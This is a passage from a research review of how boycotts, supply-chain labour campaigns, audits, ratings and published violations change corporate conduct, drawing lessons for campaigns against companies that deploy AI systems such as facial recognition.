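Companies put out more of these releases when the threat was bigger, with about 12% more for each additional newspaper article about the boycott. Well-regarded companies responded more than others, unless they had already announced a lot of good news before the boycott. Those companies seem to have felt safe, but King and McDonnell's results on targeting suggest that they weren't, because such announcements made a boycott more likely.

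These findings conflict less with those on committees than they seem to, because a company can put out a press release in the first month and set up a committee in the second year, and some companies probably do both. Newspaper coverage makes both concessions and distractions more likely, so a burst of good news from a target is weak evidence about which it will choose. To find out, campaigners have to check whether the practice they complained about has changed.

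### Political ties and government contracts

A boycott can also damage a company's ties with politicians. McDonnell and Werner (2015), in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, studied campaign contributions by American companies' political action committees, through which companies fund candidates. After a boycott, the targeted companies gave less, and politicians returned a larger share of what they did give. Politicians don't like returning money, so this is a fairly strong sign of discomfort. McDonnell and Werner argue that politicians fear being seen with a company in trouble because they want to be re-elected. When the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Goldman Sachs for allegedly deceiving investors, for example, the press listed the politicians who had taken the bank's money, and their opponents pressed them to give it back.

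Their later version looked beyond donations and found that boycotted companies also received fewer invitations to testify before Congress and fewer government contracts, according to Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses*. Politicians are especially careful to keep their distance from these companies in election years, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton's introduction to an interview with McDonnell.

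Losing public contracts would matter little to a supermarket, which sells mostly to households, but it could matter a great deal to a vendor that sells surveillance tools to public bodies, such as Flock with its number-plate cameras. But the effect depends on politicians being embarrassed by the company. A mayor who bought the cameras and believes they catch car thieves may welcome the publicity from a boycott by civil liberties groups.

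### Campaigns and changes that the data miss

All of these studies cover only campaigns that someone recorded. McDonnell and King admit that many boycotts probably got little or no press coverage, and they think it likely that none of those targets responded. If there was one unreported failure for every boycott in their sample of 210, the true concession rate would be about 11% instead of 22%.

Nobody knows what share of campaigns newspapers miss, but research on the clothing industry gives a hint. Bartley and Child compiled their list of campaigns from trade journals, then compared it with coverage in the New York Times and eight other newspapers. Using only the newspapers, they would have found just a quarter of the targeted companies in 1994 and about half in 1996. Newspaper coverage was least complete early in the cycle of protest, the stage that campaigns against AI deployers have been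 in for much of their history.

But the records also miss some successes, such as companies that settle quietly after a phone call or change because a rival was boycotted. Amer and Bonardi point out that this literature, including Lenox and Eesley's 2009 study of environmental campaigns, mostly looks at how firms react after activists attack them, and they argue that changes made in anticipation may matter more. If they are right, the concession rate understates what campaigns achieve, possibly by a lot.

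A company that concedes may also fail to do what it promised. McDonnell and colleagues took the outcome of each boycott from news articles, and journalists tend to stop covering a boycott once the company has agreed to something. This hardly matters for Toyota, since anyone with a television could see whether the advertisement was gone. But if a retailer agrees to stop matching faces, it may keep its cameras for ordinary security, and shoppers can't tell by looking at them whether the matching has stopped.

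Finally, the companies in these samples were large and American, and the campaigns had all ended by 2009, when a boycott still needed newspaper coverage to become widely known. Social media have since made boycotts much easier to start but also easier for the public to forget, so it's hard to say whether the success rate should be higher or lower now. Ownership also matters, because a privately held chain has no share price to fall and no outside shareholders to file proposals, which leaves campaigners to rely on its customers, its staff and the press.

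## Labour campaigns in supply chains: factory data, audits and experiments

Nike's board committee and annual reports gave its critics a way to engage with the company, but the critics had been complaining about how factories treated the people who made the shoes. To find out whether those people ended up better off, researchers need data on the factories and their workers. For clothing and footwear, they have government censuses, household surveys, brands' audit files and one randomised experiment.

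Campaigns in this industry work less directly than a boycott over an advertisement. Campaigners embarrass a brand, the brand presses suppliers that it doesn't own, and a factory manager in Jakarta or Dhaka decides whether to spend the money. Similarly, a supermarket that wants its face-matching software to make fewer mistakes has to press its vendor.

### Higher wages in Indonesia

Indonesian factories made shoes and clothing for Nike, Reebok and Adidas. In 1992 Harper's magazine published a short article by the activist Jeff Ballinger about Nike's workers there, and CBS broadcast a report in 1993. Major newspapers printed almost nothing about Indonesian sweatshops in 1990, but their coverage grew each year until 1996.

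Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, measured how anti-sweatshop campaigns affected wages. They compared wage growth before and after the campaigns began at foreign-owned and exporting plants, the kind that supplied the famous brands, in the regions and sectors that campaigners targeted. Wages at the targeted plants rose a great deal after inflation. Those plants also invested less and made less profit, and the smaller ones became more likely to close. Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment.

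Harrison and Scorse's *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (2005), an earlier account of the research, compares average pay. Production workers at exporting plants in textiles, footwear or clothing earned $623 a year in 1990 and $886 in 1996, both in 1996 dollars. At exporting plants in other industries, average pay rose from $824 to $905. The difference-in-differences is (886 − 623) − (905 − 824), or $182 a year. The same calculation for foreign-owned plants gives $110, which is small enough to be due to chance.

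These averages probably overstate the campaigns' effect, because the Indonesian government was raising the minimum wage steeply at the time. Exporters in other industries already paid well above the minimum and could mostly ignore the increases, while the shoe and clothing plants could not. Some of the $182 is therefore due to the minimum wage increases.

A better comparison is between plants in the same industry. Harrison and Scorse identified the districts whose shoe and clothing plants had drawn media attention and were central to the campaigns. Between 1990 and 1996, real wages at foreign-owned and exporting plants in those districts rose 20 to 25% more than at similar plants in the same industry elsewhere. The higher minimum wage raised real pay by about 25% across Indonesian manufacturing. Workers at targeted plants got both increases, and Harrison and Scorse had calculated in *Moving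 Up or Moving Out?* (2004) that the two together came to as much as 50%.

That 2004 working paper reported more mixed results on jobs than the published article did. The minimum wage cut unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points, while the campaigns did not. Targeted plants were more likely to close, but the surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the losses. Harrison and Scorse concluded that activism had probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia. The 2010 article found the extra risk of closure only at smaller plants and also reported the falls in investment and profit. Hiring at surviving plants did not help workers who lost their jobs when their own plants closed and never found another in the industry.

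Growing foreign demand for Indonesian shoes could also have raised wages without the campaigns. The share of Indonesia's manufacturing output that was exported rose from about 17% to 32% in these years. Harrison and Scorse controlled for changes in output, investment in technology, differences in productivity and profits that moved with the exchange rate. They also classified plants by their status at the start of the period, so plants that began exporting during the boom would not be counted in the targeted group.

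The most persuasive answer to this objection is that skilled workers at the targeted plants got no extra pay rise. A local boom would probably have raised their pay too, whereas campaigners were pressing for the lowest-paid workers. I would still not rule out that the targeted districts, which were home to the biggest exporters, had a tighter market for unskilled labour than the rest of the country.

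Growing demand for shoes and clothing probably explains why so few jobs disappeared. Harrison and Scorse credited it with the net gain in jobs at foreign and exporting firms. Campaigners who win the same wage rise in a shrinking industry might see more jobs lost.

There is also some dispute about who deserves credit for the rise in the minimum wage. The American government had threatened to withdraw the country's tariff privileges after labour groups complained that Indonesia suppressed unions and strikes. The complaints did not mention wages, but the Indonesian government took only small steps on unions and preferred to raise the minimum wage, which also helped to calm a growing wave of strikes. If the anti-sweatshop movement contributed to the threat, then the figure of 20 to 25% is too low.

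The data stop in 1996 because a currency crisis the following year made it almost impossible to separate the effects of any campaign from those of the crash. They therefore don't show whether the gains would have lasted.

### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing 1,134 people, most of whom worked in its garment factories. Governments, unions and shoppers criticised the brands that bought from Bangladesh. Bangladesh raised the monthly minimum wage for the least skilled garment workers from 3,000 to 5,300 taka, foreign buyers paid for many safety inspections, and large factories became warier of passing orders to small subcontractors.

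Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, estimated the combined effect of all this from six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey. They used a triple difference, which adds another comparison to difference-in-differences. In an invented example, wages in the main exporting districts rise by 25% for garment workers and 10% for everyone else, a gap of 15 points. In the rest of the country, they rise by 12% and 7%, a gap of 5 points. The triple difference is 15 − 5, or 10 points. Subtracting the second gap removes the effect of anything that changed garment workers' wages across the whole country, such as a change in fashion.

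On this measure, scrutiny raised wages by about 10% and improved working conditions by 0.80 standard deviations (the usual unit for how much people or factories differ). The conditions index covered sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, injuries, hazards and harassment. Nagashima (2024), in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*, compared the gain in conditions to a pupil moving from 50 to 58 on the scale that Japanese schools use, which can be enough to change where the pupil applies. The gain also seemed to grow from year to year.

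An earlier draft of this study, *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020), reached a much gloomier conclusion. It used the same surveys but compared garment workers with a weighted blend of other industries whose trends had matched the garment industry's before the collapse. It also found that working conditions improved, by 0.45 standard deviations. The average effect on wages was close to zero, but the effect on women's wages went from a 20% rise in 2013 to a 25% fall by 2016. By then, women were also working about 3.4 more hours a week.

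The published design is probably better because it can subtract shocks that hit garment workers throughout the country. Its groups also followed similar trends before the collapse, and Bossavie and colleagues checked the market shares of other clothing exporters for signs of an unrelated upheaval. But the estimate moves from a large loss for women to a gain for workers in general when the comparison group changes, so it should carry less weight than a single figure of 10% suggests. The finding that conditions improved is more reliable because it appears in both versions.

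Neither version shows how much of the wage gain came from the new minimum wage, because Bossavie and colleagues count it as one of the responses to the disaster. The minimum applied to garment factories in every district, so the triple difference removes some of its effect. The triple-difference estimate still includes any gain that came from factories in exporting districts obeying the law more carefully because foreign buyers were watching.

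The factories paid for most of the safety repairs to their buildings themselves, while buyers kept pressing them for lower prices. Some raised their workers' production targets to cover the cost, and others closed. The number of factories registered with the trade association fell noticeably after the collapse, but total employment in the industry did not, which suggests that work moved from smaller factories to larger ones.

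A campaign that drove the brands out of Bangladesh would have hurt the people it meant to help. Koenig and Poncet (2019), in *Reputation and (un)fair trade*, looked for such an exit in monthly French customs records, comparing importers that activists and the press had linked to Rana Plaza with other importers. The published version, *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices*, reports that French textile imports from Bangladesh rose continuously after the disaster. It also reports that the linked retailers' total imports did not drop, so shoppers evidently kept buying their clothes.

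After the Rana Plaza collapse, the named brands' purchases from Bangladesh fell relative to those of other importers, while their purchases from Portugal, Morocco and Turkey rose, according to the Paris School of Economics' research summary, *The effect of the Rana Plaza collapse on multinational firms' imports* (2021). Koenig and Poncet interpret this as an attempt to protect the brands' reputations. Bangladesh as a whole lost little, because other buyers kept ordering. But the buyers who shifted away were the ones under the most scrutiny, so some factories may have ended up selling to customers who asked less about working conditions.

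All of this followed the deadliest accident in the history of the garment industry, so it is better read as an upper limit on what international attention can achieve than as the usual effect of a watchlist.

### What audits miss

Brands mostly respond to labour campaigns by writing a code of conduct and sending auditors to check that suppliers follow it. Over 90% of the 250 largest global corporations had such codes by 2008.

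The best-studied early audits are Nike's. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, by Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause, covers more than 800 of Nike's suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Monitoring alone produced only limited results, despite the money and staff Nike put into it. According to the working paper, conditions improved significantly where monitoring was combined with help on root causes, such as teaching factories to schedule their work and improve quality.

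This makes sense for a problem like overtime. A factory that plans badly, or whose customer changes an order at the last minute, will make people work late even if the code of conduct limits their hours. Nike found that its own purchasing practices had caused some of the overtime violations its auditors recorded.

Nike then promoted lean manufacturing, a way of organising production that cuts waste and gives workers more responsibility for quality, among suppliers in 11 developing countries. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) compared more than 300 factories over time. Factories that adopted the method were 15 percentage points less likely to break labour standards, mostly those on wages and hours, but their health and safety did not improve. Better scheduling reduces late nights, but there is no reason to expect it to remove hazards such as blocked fire exits.

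Audit results also vary with who conducts the audit and who pays for it. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when they had less experience or training, when they were all men, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit.

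A brand can therefore improve its apparent record by changing its auditors without changing its factories. Some of the pattern may be real, since a factory might have fixed what the first visit found before the second. But that doesn't explain why results vary with who pays for the audit or with the sex of the auditors. AI deployers often commission outside checks of their own systems or rely on checks that the vendor commissioned. A campaign group that copies these results into a scorecard is trusting the equivalent of a supplier-paid audit.

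### Threatening to stop buying

Many researchers and buyers had come to believe that auditors should advise suppliers rather than police them, because frightened suppliers hide their problems. The three researchers who studied auditors' blind spots also found, in other work, that auditors seemed to be more effective when they had cooperative relationships with suppliers. Gap, the American clothing retailer, tried the cooperative approach for years and then added threats, which made it possible to compare the two.

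Gap's auditors checked each factory for more than 700 kinds of violation, and a factory failed if its overall score, calculated by a formula, was below a fixed level. Until mid-2016, Gap gave failing factories extra visits, a plan to fix the violations and technical help. After that, Gap's buyers, who placed the orders, also warned these factories that they could lose the business. New managers had made the change, partly because of the pressure on clothing companies after Rana Plaza. Under an informal "two strikes" rule, a failing factory normally had one more chance to pass.

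Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, used ten years of these scores from 1,366 factories in 33 countries. To avoid selection bias, they compared factories that just failed with factories that just passed. This regression discontinuity design has the same logic as comparing fines just above and just below the amount that triggers a press release. A single violation, such as an exit blocked on the day of the visit, could decide whether a factory near the line passed. Managers couldn't aim to just pass, because even the auditors didn't know a factory's score until they returned to the office and entered the violations.

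From 2010 to 2014, failing an audit had no detectable effect on a factory's next score. Factories that had narrowly failed scored 1.2 points lower at the next audit than factories that had narrowly passed, with a margin of error running from 4.0 points lower to 1.6 points higher. After Gap introduced the threat, factories that had narrowly failed scored 11.6 points (0.8 standard deviations) higher than those that had narrowly passed and so received no warning, and they were 22 percentage points more likely to pass. Under the current scoring system, the share of failing factories that passed their next audit also rose, from 64% before the threat to 85% after it.

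The evidence is weakest for the year or so between Gap's change to its scoring formula in 2015 and its introduction of the threat. The estimate for that period is compatible with anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 15. The solid finding of no effect therefore comes from the old formula, while the solid finding of an effect comes from the new one. I doubt that the formula explains the difference, because Amengual and Distelhorst also saw the improvement in audits by Better Work, a separate programme run by two international agencies. The result applies only to factories near the line between passing and failing. A factory that failed by 40 points might have found the threat more frightening, or might have given up.

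Rising demand and minimum wages are much less of a problem for this study than for the Indonesian one, because they would affect factories on both sides of the line alike.

The concession rule fits these suppliers too. Before 2016 they could expect almost no damage from failing an audit, and they did little to improve. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that the suppliers that improved most had long relationships with Gap, and so had more to lose, or faced many competitors for its orders.

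Buyers seldom reward factories for improving labour conditions. In *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2020) matched audits with orders at a clothing and equipment retailer with a strong reputation for looking after labour conditions. The retailer dropped factories with poor records, but factories that improved did not get larger orders.

Threatening to drop suppliers can harm workers in ways that audit scores don't measure. When Gap dropped a factory, the workers there lost Gap's orders, and the factory could look for a customer that had no code of conduct. The factory also disappeared from Gap's audit records, so the scores cover only the suppliers that stayed.

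In the Gap case, the company's promise to monitor its suppliers had almost no effect until the people who placed the orders became involved. If a retailer similarly promises to "work with its vendor" on errors in facial recognition, campaigners can ask whether the person who signs the contract has said the retailer will cancel it if the errors continue.

### An experiment with safety committees

The strongest evidence comes from Bangladesh. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) persuaded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety to choose at random which factories it would press first. The Alliance was a coalition of 29 mostly North American buyers, including Walmart, Target, Costco and Gap, that formed after the Rana Plaza collapse.

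After the collapse, the Bangladeshi government ordered factories with 50 or more workers to set up safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted, and the government did little to enforce the order. When the study began, nearly all the factories in it had a committee on paper, but 10% of these committees had never met and only 15% had ever carried out a risk assessment.

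The Alliance brought in all of its programmes in stages, so Boudreau randomised the order. Of 84 supplier factories with nearly 92,000 workers, she assigned 41 to go first and 43 to wait. The factories didn't know they were in an experiment. At each factory in the first group, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days, approved a plan of legally required activities, and then spent six months checking by phone, email and visits that the committee had carried it out. Factories that kept failing to send proof moved closer to suspension, which meant losing all 29 buyers at once. The Alliance was one of the study's several funders, but it had no right to review or block the results.

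Boudreau's team visited each factory for a full day three times: before the programme, about five months later and about ten months after the start. They interviewed 20 randomly chosen workers, went through the paperwork and, on the later visits, walked the factory floor with a safety checklist. Four factories dropped out, leaving 80. The main results at the second visit were these:

| Outcome | Effect of enforcement |
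|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | up 0.22 standard deviations |
| Committees that had carried out a risk assessment | 56%, against 15% in the waiting group |
| Observed safety and awareness of safety | up about 0.16 standard deviations |
| Workers visiting the factory clinic each day | down 15 to 16% (62 factories, borderline significance) |
| Injuries in the official register | up 25%, not statistically significant |
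| Wages | down about 1.5%, not statistically significant |
| Employment | down about 1%, not statistically significant |

The two measures of harm move in opposite directions, as Boudreau had expected they might. A stronger committee makes the factory safer, but it also makes workers more willing to report minor injuries. Minor injuries accounted for the rise in registered injuries, while serious injuries fell slightly, if at all. Anyone who counts AI incidents will face the same problem, since a company that starts recording its errors properly will look worse than one that doesn't.

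The gains were small. Workers were more likely to wear protective equipment and to use machines with guards in place. Structural repairs went no faster, probably because they were expensive. No one died at any of the factories during the study, so it can't show whether committees prevent disasters like Rana Plaza. Workers' job satisfaction fell at first.

Most of the improvement happened at factories that were already well managed. The badly managed ones barely changed, and their workers became less happy. This finding gives little reason to hope that pressure will fix the worst offenders. It fits the Nike research, in which monitoring worked when a factory also improved its management.

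By the third visit, a few months after the intensive checking had stopped, the factories in the first group were still obeying the law better than the others. Their lead on safety had shrunk and could have been due to chance. The effect on job satisfaction had turned positive, but it was clear only at the well-managed factories. A few months is a short time to test whether the gains last, and the Alliance could still suspend the factories.

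Boudreau's team also found errors in the Alliance's own monitoring. Of the 36 factories that had gone through the programme by the second visit, 13 had committees that had never carried out a risk assessment, though the Alliance's records showed that they had. In a couple of cases the factory had faked the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The buyers were therefore wrong about more than a third of these factories, even with dedicated staff, the right to enter the building and a serious threat. An outside group without those advantages should expect to be wrong more often if it relies on what a company tells it about follow-through.

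Because chance decided who went first, growing demand for clothing or a higher minimum wage can't explain the difference between the two groups. No list of statistical controls gives as strong a guarantee. But random assignment doesn't show that the result holds elsewhere, and other programmes have had greater drawbacks. According to Boudreau's summary, *Responsible Sourcing?*, a study of multinational companies' rules for suppliers in Costa Rica, found that the affected suppliers sold less and employed fewer people, though their workers earned more and the country benefited overall.

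The experiment also tests only the last step of a campaign, when large buyers enforce a rule in a factory. Those buyers tried to enforce it only because a disaster pushed them to act.

### Voluntary codes and binding agreements

Gap and the Alliance were both keeping promises that no outsider could enforce. By contrast, within a month of Rana Plaza, European brands had begun signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract with labour unions that committed them to five years of safety inspections and repairs. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to legally binding arbitration. Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and the arbitration clause, and formed the Alliance instead.

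The Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years, against a supplier base of between 600 and 700, so a voluntary scheme can be quite hard on suppliers. The important difference between the Alliance and the Accord was in how brands could be held to account. If an Alliance member had stopped paying attention, other members and the press could have complained but done little else. The Accord's unions could take brands to arbitration, and in 2016 they brought cases against two of them at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million, most of which went to repairs.

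It is harder to show that the binding agreement made factories safer. Bossavie and colleagues measured the whole garment industry without separating Accord factories from Alliance ones, and Boudreau studied only Alliance factories. Selection bias is also possible here, because the brands that signed a contract with unions may have been the ones already inclined to spend money on safety.

Both schemes had a five-year term, so whether they lasted beyond it is a fairer test. The voluntary Alliance closed on schedule at the end of 2018. Of its 29 members, 22 joined a successor, Nirapon, which still required suppliers to run a similar committee programme and was operating in mid-2023. The other seven left, and no one could hold them to any commitments. The Accord was binding, and its brands and unions renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2023 and extended it to Pakistan. In Bangladesh, however, the inspections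 lost some independence in 2020, when they passed to a new council on which factory owners sit alongside the brands and unions. Some labour groups feared this would weaken the inspections.

The Fair Food Program, which covers farm workers in the United States, has a stricter design. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, an organisation of farm workers in Florida, spent years pressing restaurant and supermarket chains to sign contracts with it. Companies that sign, including McDonald's and Walmart, pay pickers a small premium per pound of tomatoes and must stop buying from any grower the programme suspends, for example over forced labour. Workers can call a complaint line at any hour, and a separate body investigates. The programme has spread from Florida's tomato fields to other states and crops.

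This solves two of the problems in the factory studies. The threat to stop buying doesn't depend on which manager is in charge, as it did at Gap, and the information comes from workers all year round instead of from an auditor who visits for a day or two. The premium also means that buyers carry some of the cost, whereas Bangladeshi factory owners mostly had to bear theirs alone. The evidence on results comes mainly from case histories and the programme's own records, so there is no estimate to compare with Boudreau's.

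American garment unions did something similar for much of the twentieth century. Their "jobbers agreements" made clothing brands pay contractors a fair price, limited how freely brands could switch between contractors, and made brands directly liable for some labour costs. Such agreements remain rare. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* concludes that no alternative to voluntary codes has grown to a significant scale, so it is still worth making the codes work better.

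The reason is probably that a company gives up a lot by signing. Wendy's refused to join the Fair Food Program, and the Coalition called a boycott of it in 2016. Brands signed the Accord after more than a thousand people had died and the brands' labels had been found in the rubble. A campaign over facial recognition or hiring software will rarely put that much pressure on a company, so a deployer that concedes is far more likely to offer a policy than a contract. If campaigners can get only a policy, the Gap and Alliance results suggest asking for a named penalty for the vendor, a manager with the power to impose it, and inspections by someone whom neither the company nor the vendor pays.

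## Ratings, rankings and published violations

Campaigners who can't win a contract or get a large buyer to cancel orders can still publish a grade. Rating agencies have graded companies' social and environmental records since the early 1990s, and government inspectors publish the names of firms that break the rules. Researchers have compared how firms behaved before and after they were rated or named, usually where there was no boycott or protest. These ratings and published violations are the closest older parallel to a scorecard of AI deployers.

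A rating can affect a firm through people who never join a campaign. Some investors avoid companies with poor ratings. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley 2015) points out that even investors who don't care about the environment may read a poor rating as a warning of clean-up bills. Staff may object to a poor rating, and job applicants may prefer a competitor. Managers also compare their firm with others, and ratings make that comparison public and show low-rated firms which competitors to copy. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel 2007) stresses that a poor rating from a credible outsider embarrasses a firm by threatening its standing as a respectable company, which its managers then want to restore.

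Ratings, rankings and published violations all raise the loss a firm expects if it refuses to change (pD in the concession rule). The campaign group pays only for research and publishing.

### Firms that never asked for a rating

Companies that sign up for a rating usually expect a good one, so comparing them with other firms would mostly measure selection bias. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, avoided this by studying KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency that rates companies for socially minded investors. KLD chose companies by size alone. It began rating all of the 1,000 largest listed American companies in 2001 and added the next 2,000 in 2003. Hundreds of firms therefore got an environmental rating they hadn't requested, while similar firms stayed unrated.

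KLD listed each firm's environmental strengths, such as recycling, and its concerns, such as hazardous waste. Chatterji and Toffel called a rating poor if the firm had at least one concern and no strengths. They measured the weight of toxic chemicals that each firm released per year, which American law requires plants in industries such as mining, paper and chemicals to report. In an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 650 firms, those with poor ratings went on to cut their pollution more than unrated firms and firms with better ratings did.

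Among the poorly rated firms, the biggest improvements came from those in heavily regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve. Chatterji and Toffel assumed that a firm had cheap options if it polluted more than normal for its size and industry, because it had probably not yet made the easy changes. Sharkey and Bromley mention some very easy ones. An electronics firm reduced its lead emissions by replacing a plating bath every 24 months instead of every 18, and supervisors at a chemicals firm began checking for leaks every four hours.

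KLD chose which firms to rate by size, but it did not assign poor ratings at random. A firm that had an unusually dirty year was more likely to get a poor rating, and its emissions would probably have fallen the next year anyway. Sharkey and Bromley, who studied the same expansion in KLD's coverage, found that poorly rated and better-rated firms both cut their emissions relative to unrated firms, with no statistically detectable difference between the two groups. It is fairly safe to conclude that being rated led firms to cut emissions, but less certain that poor ratings were the cause.

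A group that grades AI deployers could copy KLD's method and grade, say, the 200 largest retailers in a country whether or not they disclose anything. Firms then couldn't escape the list by writing vaguer privacy notices. The group could later check whether its grades had any effect by comparing these retailers with the 201st to 300th largest. Chatterji and Toffel's results suggest that the first firms to change their practices would be those with a cheap fix, such as a shop that can switch off face matching and keep its ordinary cameras.

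### When a firm's rivals are rated

KLD's expansion also meant that more and more of each firm's competitors had a rating. Sharkey and Bromley followed 252 firms from 2000 to 2004. They identified each firm's competitors by comparing the product descriptions in companies' annual filings, then calculated the share of those competitors that KLD rated each year.

On average, when the share of rated competitors rose by one percentage point, a firm's toxic emissions were about 6.6% lower the next year. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, which implies that a ten-point rise would halve a firm's emissions. Sharkey and Bromley measured emissions on a logarithmic scale, on which a drop from 1,000 pounds to nothing counts as much as a drop from 100 million pounds to 100,000. They also could allow for the general fall in emissions only by assuming that it followed a straight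 line, while nearly every firm's share of rated competitors was rising in the same few years.

Firms with neutral, mixed or good ratings cut their emissions as more of their competitors were rated, whatever their industry. Firms with poor ratings did so only where competition was strong or regulation was heavy. Unrated firms did so only in heavily regulated industries, which here meant mining, oil exploration, paper, chemicals, petroleum refining, metals and utilities. In those industries the effect on unrated firms was about as large, per point, as the average effect on all firms. In other industries it was indistinguishable from zero.

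An unrated firm may have cut its emissions because it expected to be rated soon, or because it learned from a rated competitor at a trade association. Sharkey and Bromley couldn't separate these reasons. They did look for signs that firms were simply under-reporting their pollution. If so, the reductions should have been smaller in states that inspect plants more often, where lying is riskier, and they weren't. (The inspection figures came from 2009, several years after the ratings, so this is a rough check.)

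They concluded that policymakers should use ratings alongside regulation and competition, and shouldn't expect ratings alone to change firms. A list that names only some of the AI deployers in an industry will therefore probably change what the others do only where a regulator already takes an interest. British or Australian retailers that scan faces have to consider a privacy regulator, but an employer in a place with no rules on hiring software can ignore a rival's F. Four years is a short time, though, and unrated firms may just have been slower to respond.

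### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The strongest evidence that naming one firm changes what others do comes from a government agency. In May 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, told its regional offices to issue a press release describing a firm's violations when the fines from an inspection reached a set amount, and to send it to local newspapers and trade magazines. The threshold was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. OSHA didn't announce the cut-off, so firms had no reason to aim for a fine just below it.

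*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cut-off as a natural experiment and looked at what OSHA inspectors later found at other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

The offices followed the rule only loosely, so a fine just above the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit at workplaces within 5 km of a firm just above the cut-off than at those near a firm just below it. Because crossing the cut-off changed whether there was a press release in only about a quarter of cases, the effect of a press release itself is 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7 fewer violations per visit. Inspectors otherwise found 2.3, so this is a fall of 73%.

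The effect shrank with distance but was still there at 50 km, according to the online appendix in which Johnson gives these figures (the percentages follow from the other two columns):

| Same-industry workplaces within | Violations per inspection without a press release | Change after a press release | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 2.3 | −1.68 | −73% |
| 10 km | 2.3 | −0.84 | −37% |
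| 25 km | 2.2 | −0.81 | −37% |
| 50 km | 2.2 | −0.66 | −30% |

News reports tend to quote the 73% figure, but its margin of error is wide, from about a fifth of the violations to all of them. The estimates for larger areas use far more inspections and are more precise. The effect was about as large in the third year as in the first six months.

Several checks support the result. Johnson repeated the analysis with made-up cut-offs and found no effect at them. Two regions had used the $40,000 rule for years before 2009, and the effect appeared in their earlier data but not in that of the other regions. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) reported that workplaces in other industries didn't respond at any distance, so local safety drives are an unlikely explanation.

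OSHA would have had to carry out 210 more inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The earlier draft put the number at 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 km. In a later talk, Johnson (2022) said that workplaces within 50 km improved about 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected every one of them. Inspections are a weak deterrent because OSHA visits few workplaces and its fines are low, so it is easier for a press release to compare well with them.

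The named workplaces also seemed to improve, but the evidence for this is weak. Firms fined just above the cut-off had fewer violations at later inspections. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint or an accident, the difference shrank enough that it could have been due to chance. A researcher who looked only at named firms, as most studies of boycotts do, might have concluded that the press releases did little.

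Other employers may have cleaned up because they feared OSHA or because they feared the publicity. If they had been trying to guess what OSHA would look for next, they would have fixed mainly the kinds of violation that the press release described, but Johnson found that they fixed other kinds just as much. A press release cut violations at workplaces within 10 km by about 1.8 per inspection in counties where unions were strong, and had no effect where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that workers with some bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, and that employers improve to avoid those demands. The effect was also larger in areas whose main newspaper was small and local, since such papers were more likely to print the story.

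Business customers may also notice published violations. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson taught, reported that Starbucks dropped a flavourings maker a week after OSHA issued a press release about the supplier's safety violations. A former OSHA director told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients feared the press releases more than the fines.

Managers' concern for their own careers seems to affect how companies respond when their peers are punished. D'Acunto, Weber and Xie (2023), in *Punish One, Teach A Hundred*, studied state-owned companies in China whose peers had been punished for misconduct. The unpunished companies cut back their financial guarantees, and the reaction was stronger where the chief executive's career was more at stake or the company had less to lose by cutting them.

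Based on the OSHA results, a group that monitors AI deployers could probably get more local news coverage from a separate notice about each shop or warehouse than from a national table of 300 companies. Each notice would name the town and describe what the system did there, much like what OSHA sent out. This would probably work best on uses of AI that affect staff, such as software that sets shifts or tracks pace, in places where a union can raise the matter with management. It would probably work less well for shoppers whom a camera misidentifies, because they have no union and most of them never meet each other.

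### Praise that backfires

A good rating can lead a company to do less. In the early 1990s, the ratings firm KLD rated companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms, as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits to charity. KLD hoped that the others would give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos found that the others didn't react, while the companies rated as generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from an average of a little over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. They describe their research in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* on CLS Blue Sky Blog. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.)

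Lewis and Carlos point out that the gap between the generous firms and the rest had lasted for many years before the rating, so the generous firms were not simply returning to normal after a year of unusually large donations. They think these firms cut back because investors at the time wanted companies to maximise returns to shareholders, and being publicly rated as generous made a company look wasteful. Financial analysts and large investors did later mark down favourably rated firms. Managers may also have disliked the extra scrutiny.

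This result conflicts with Sharkey and Bromley's, in which firms with good or neutral ratings kept improving. Pollution differs from charity in that few investors want more of it, and cutting it can save money. A good grade seems not to reduce firms' efforts when the important audiences agree that the conduct is good.

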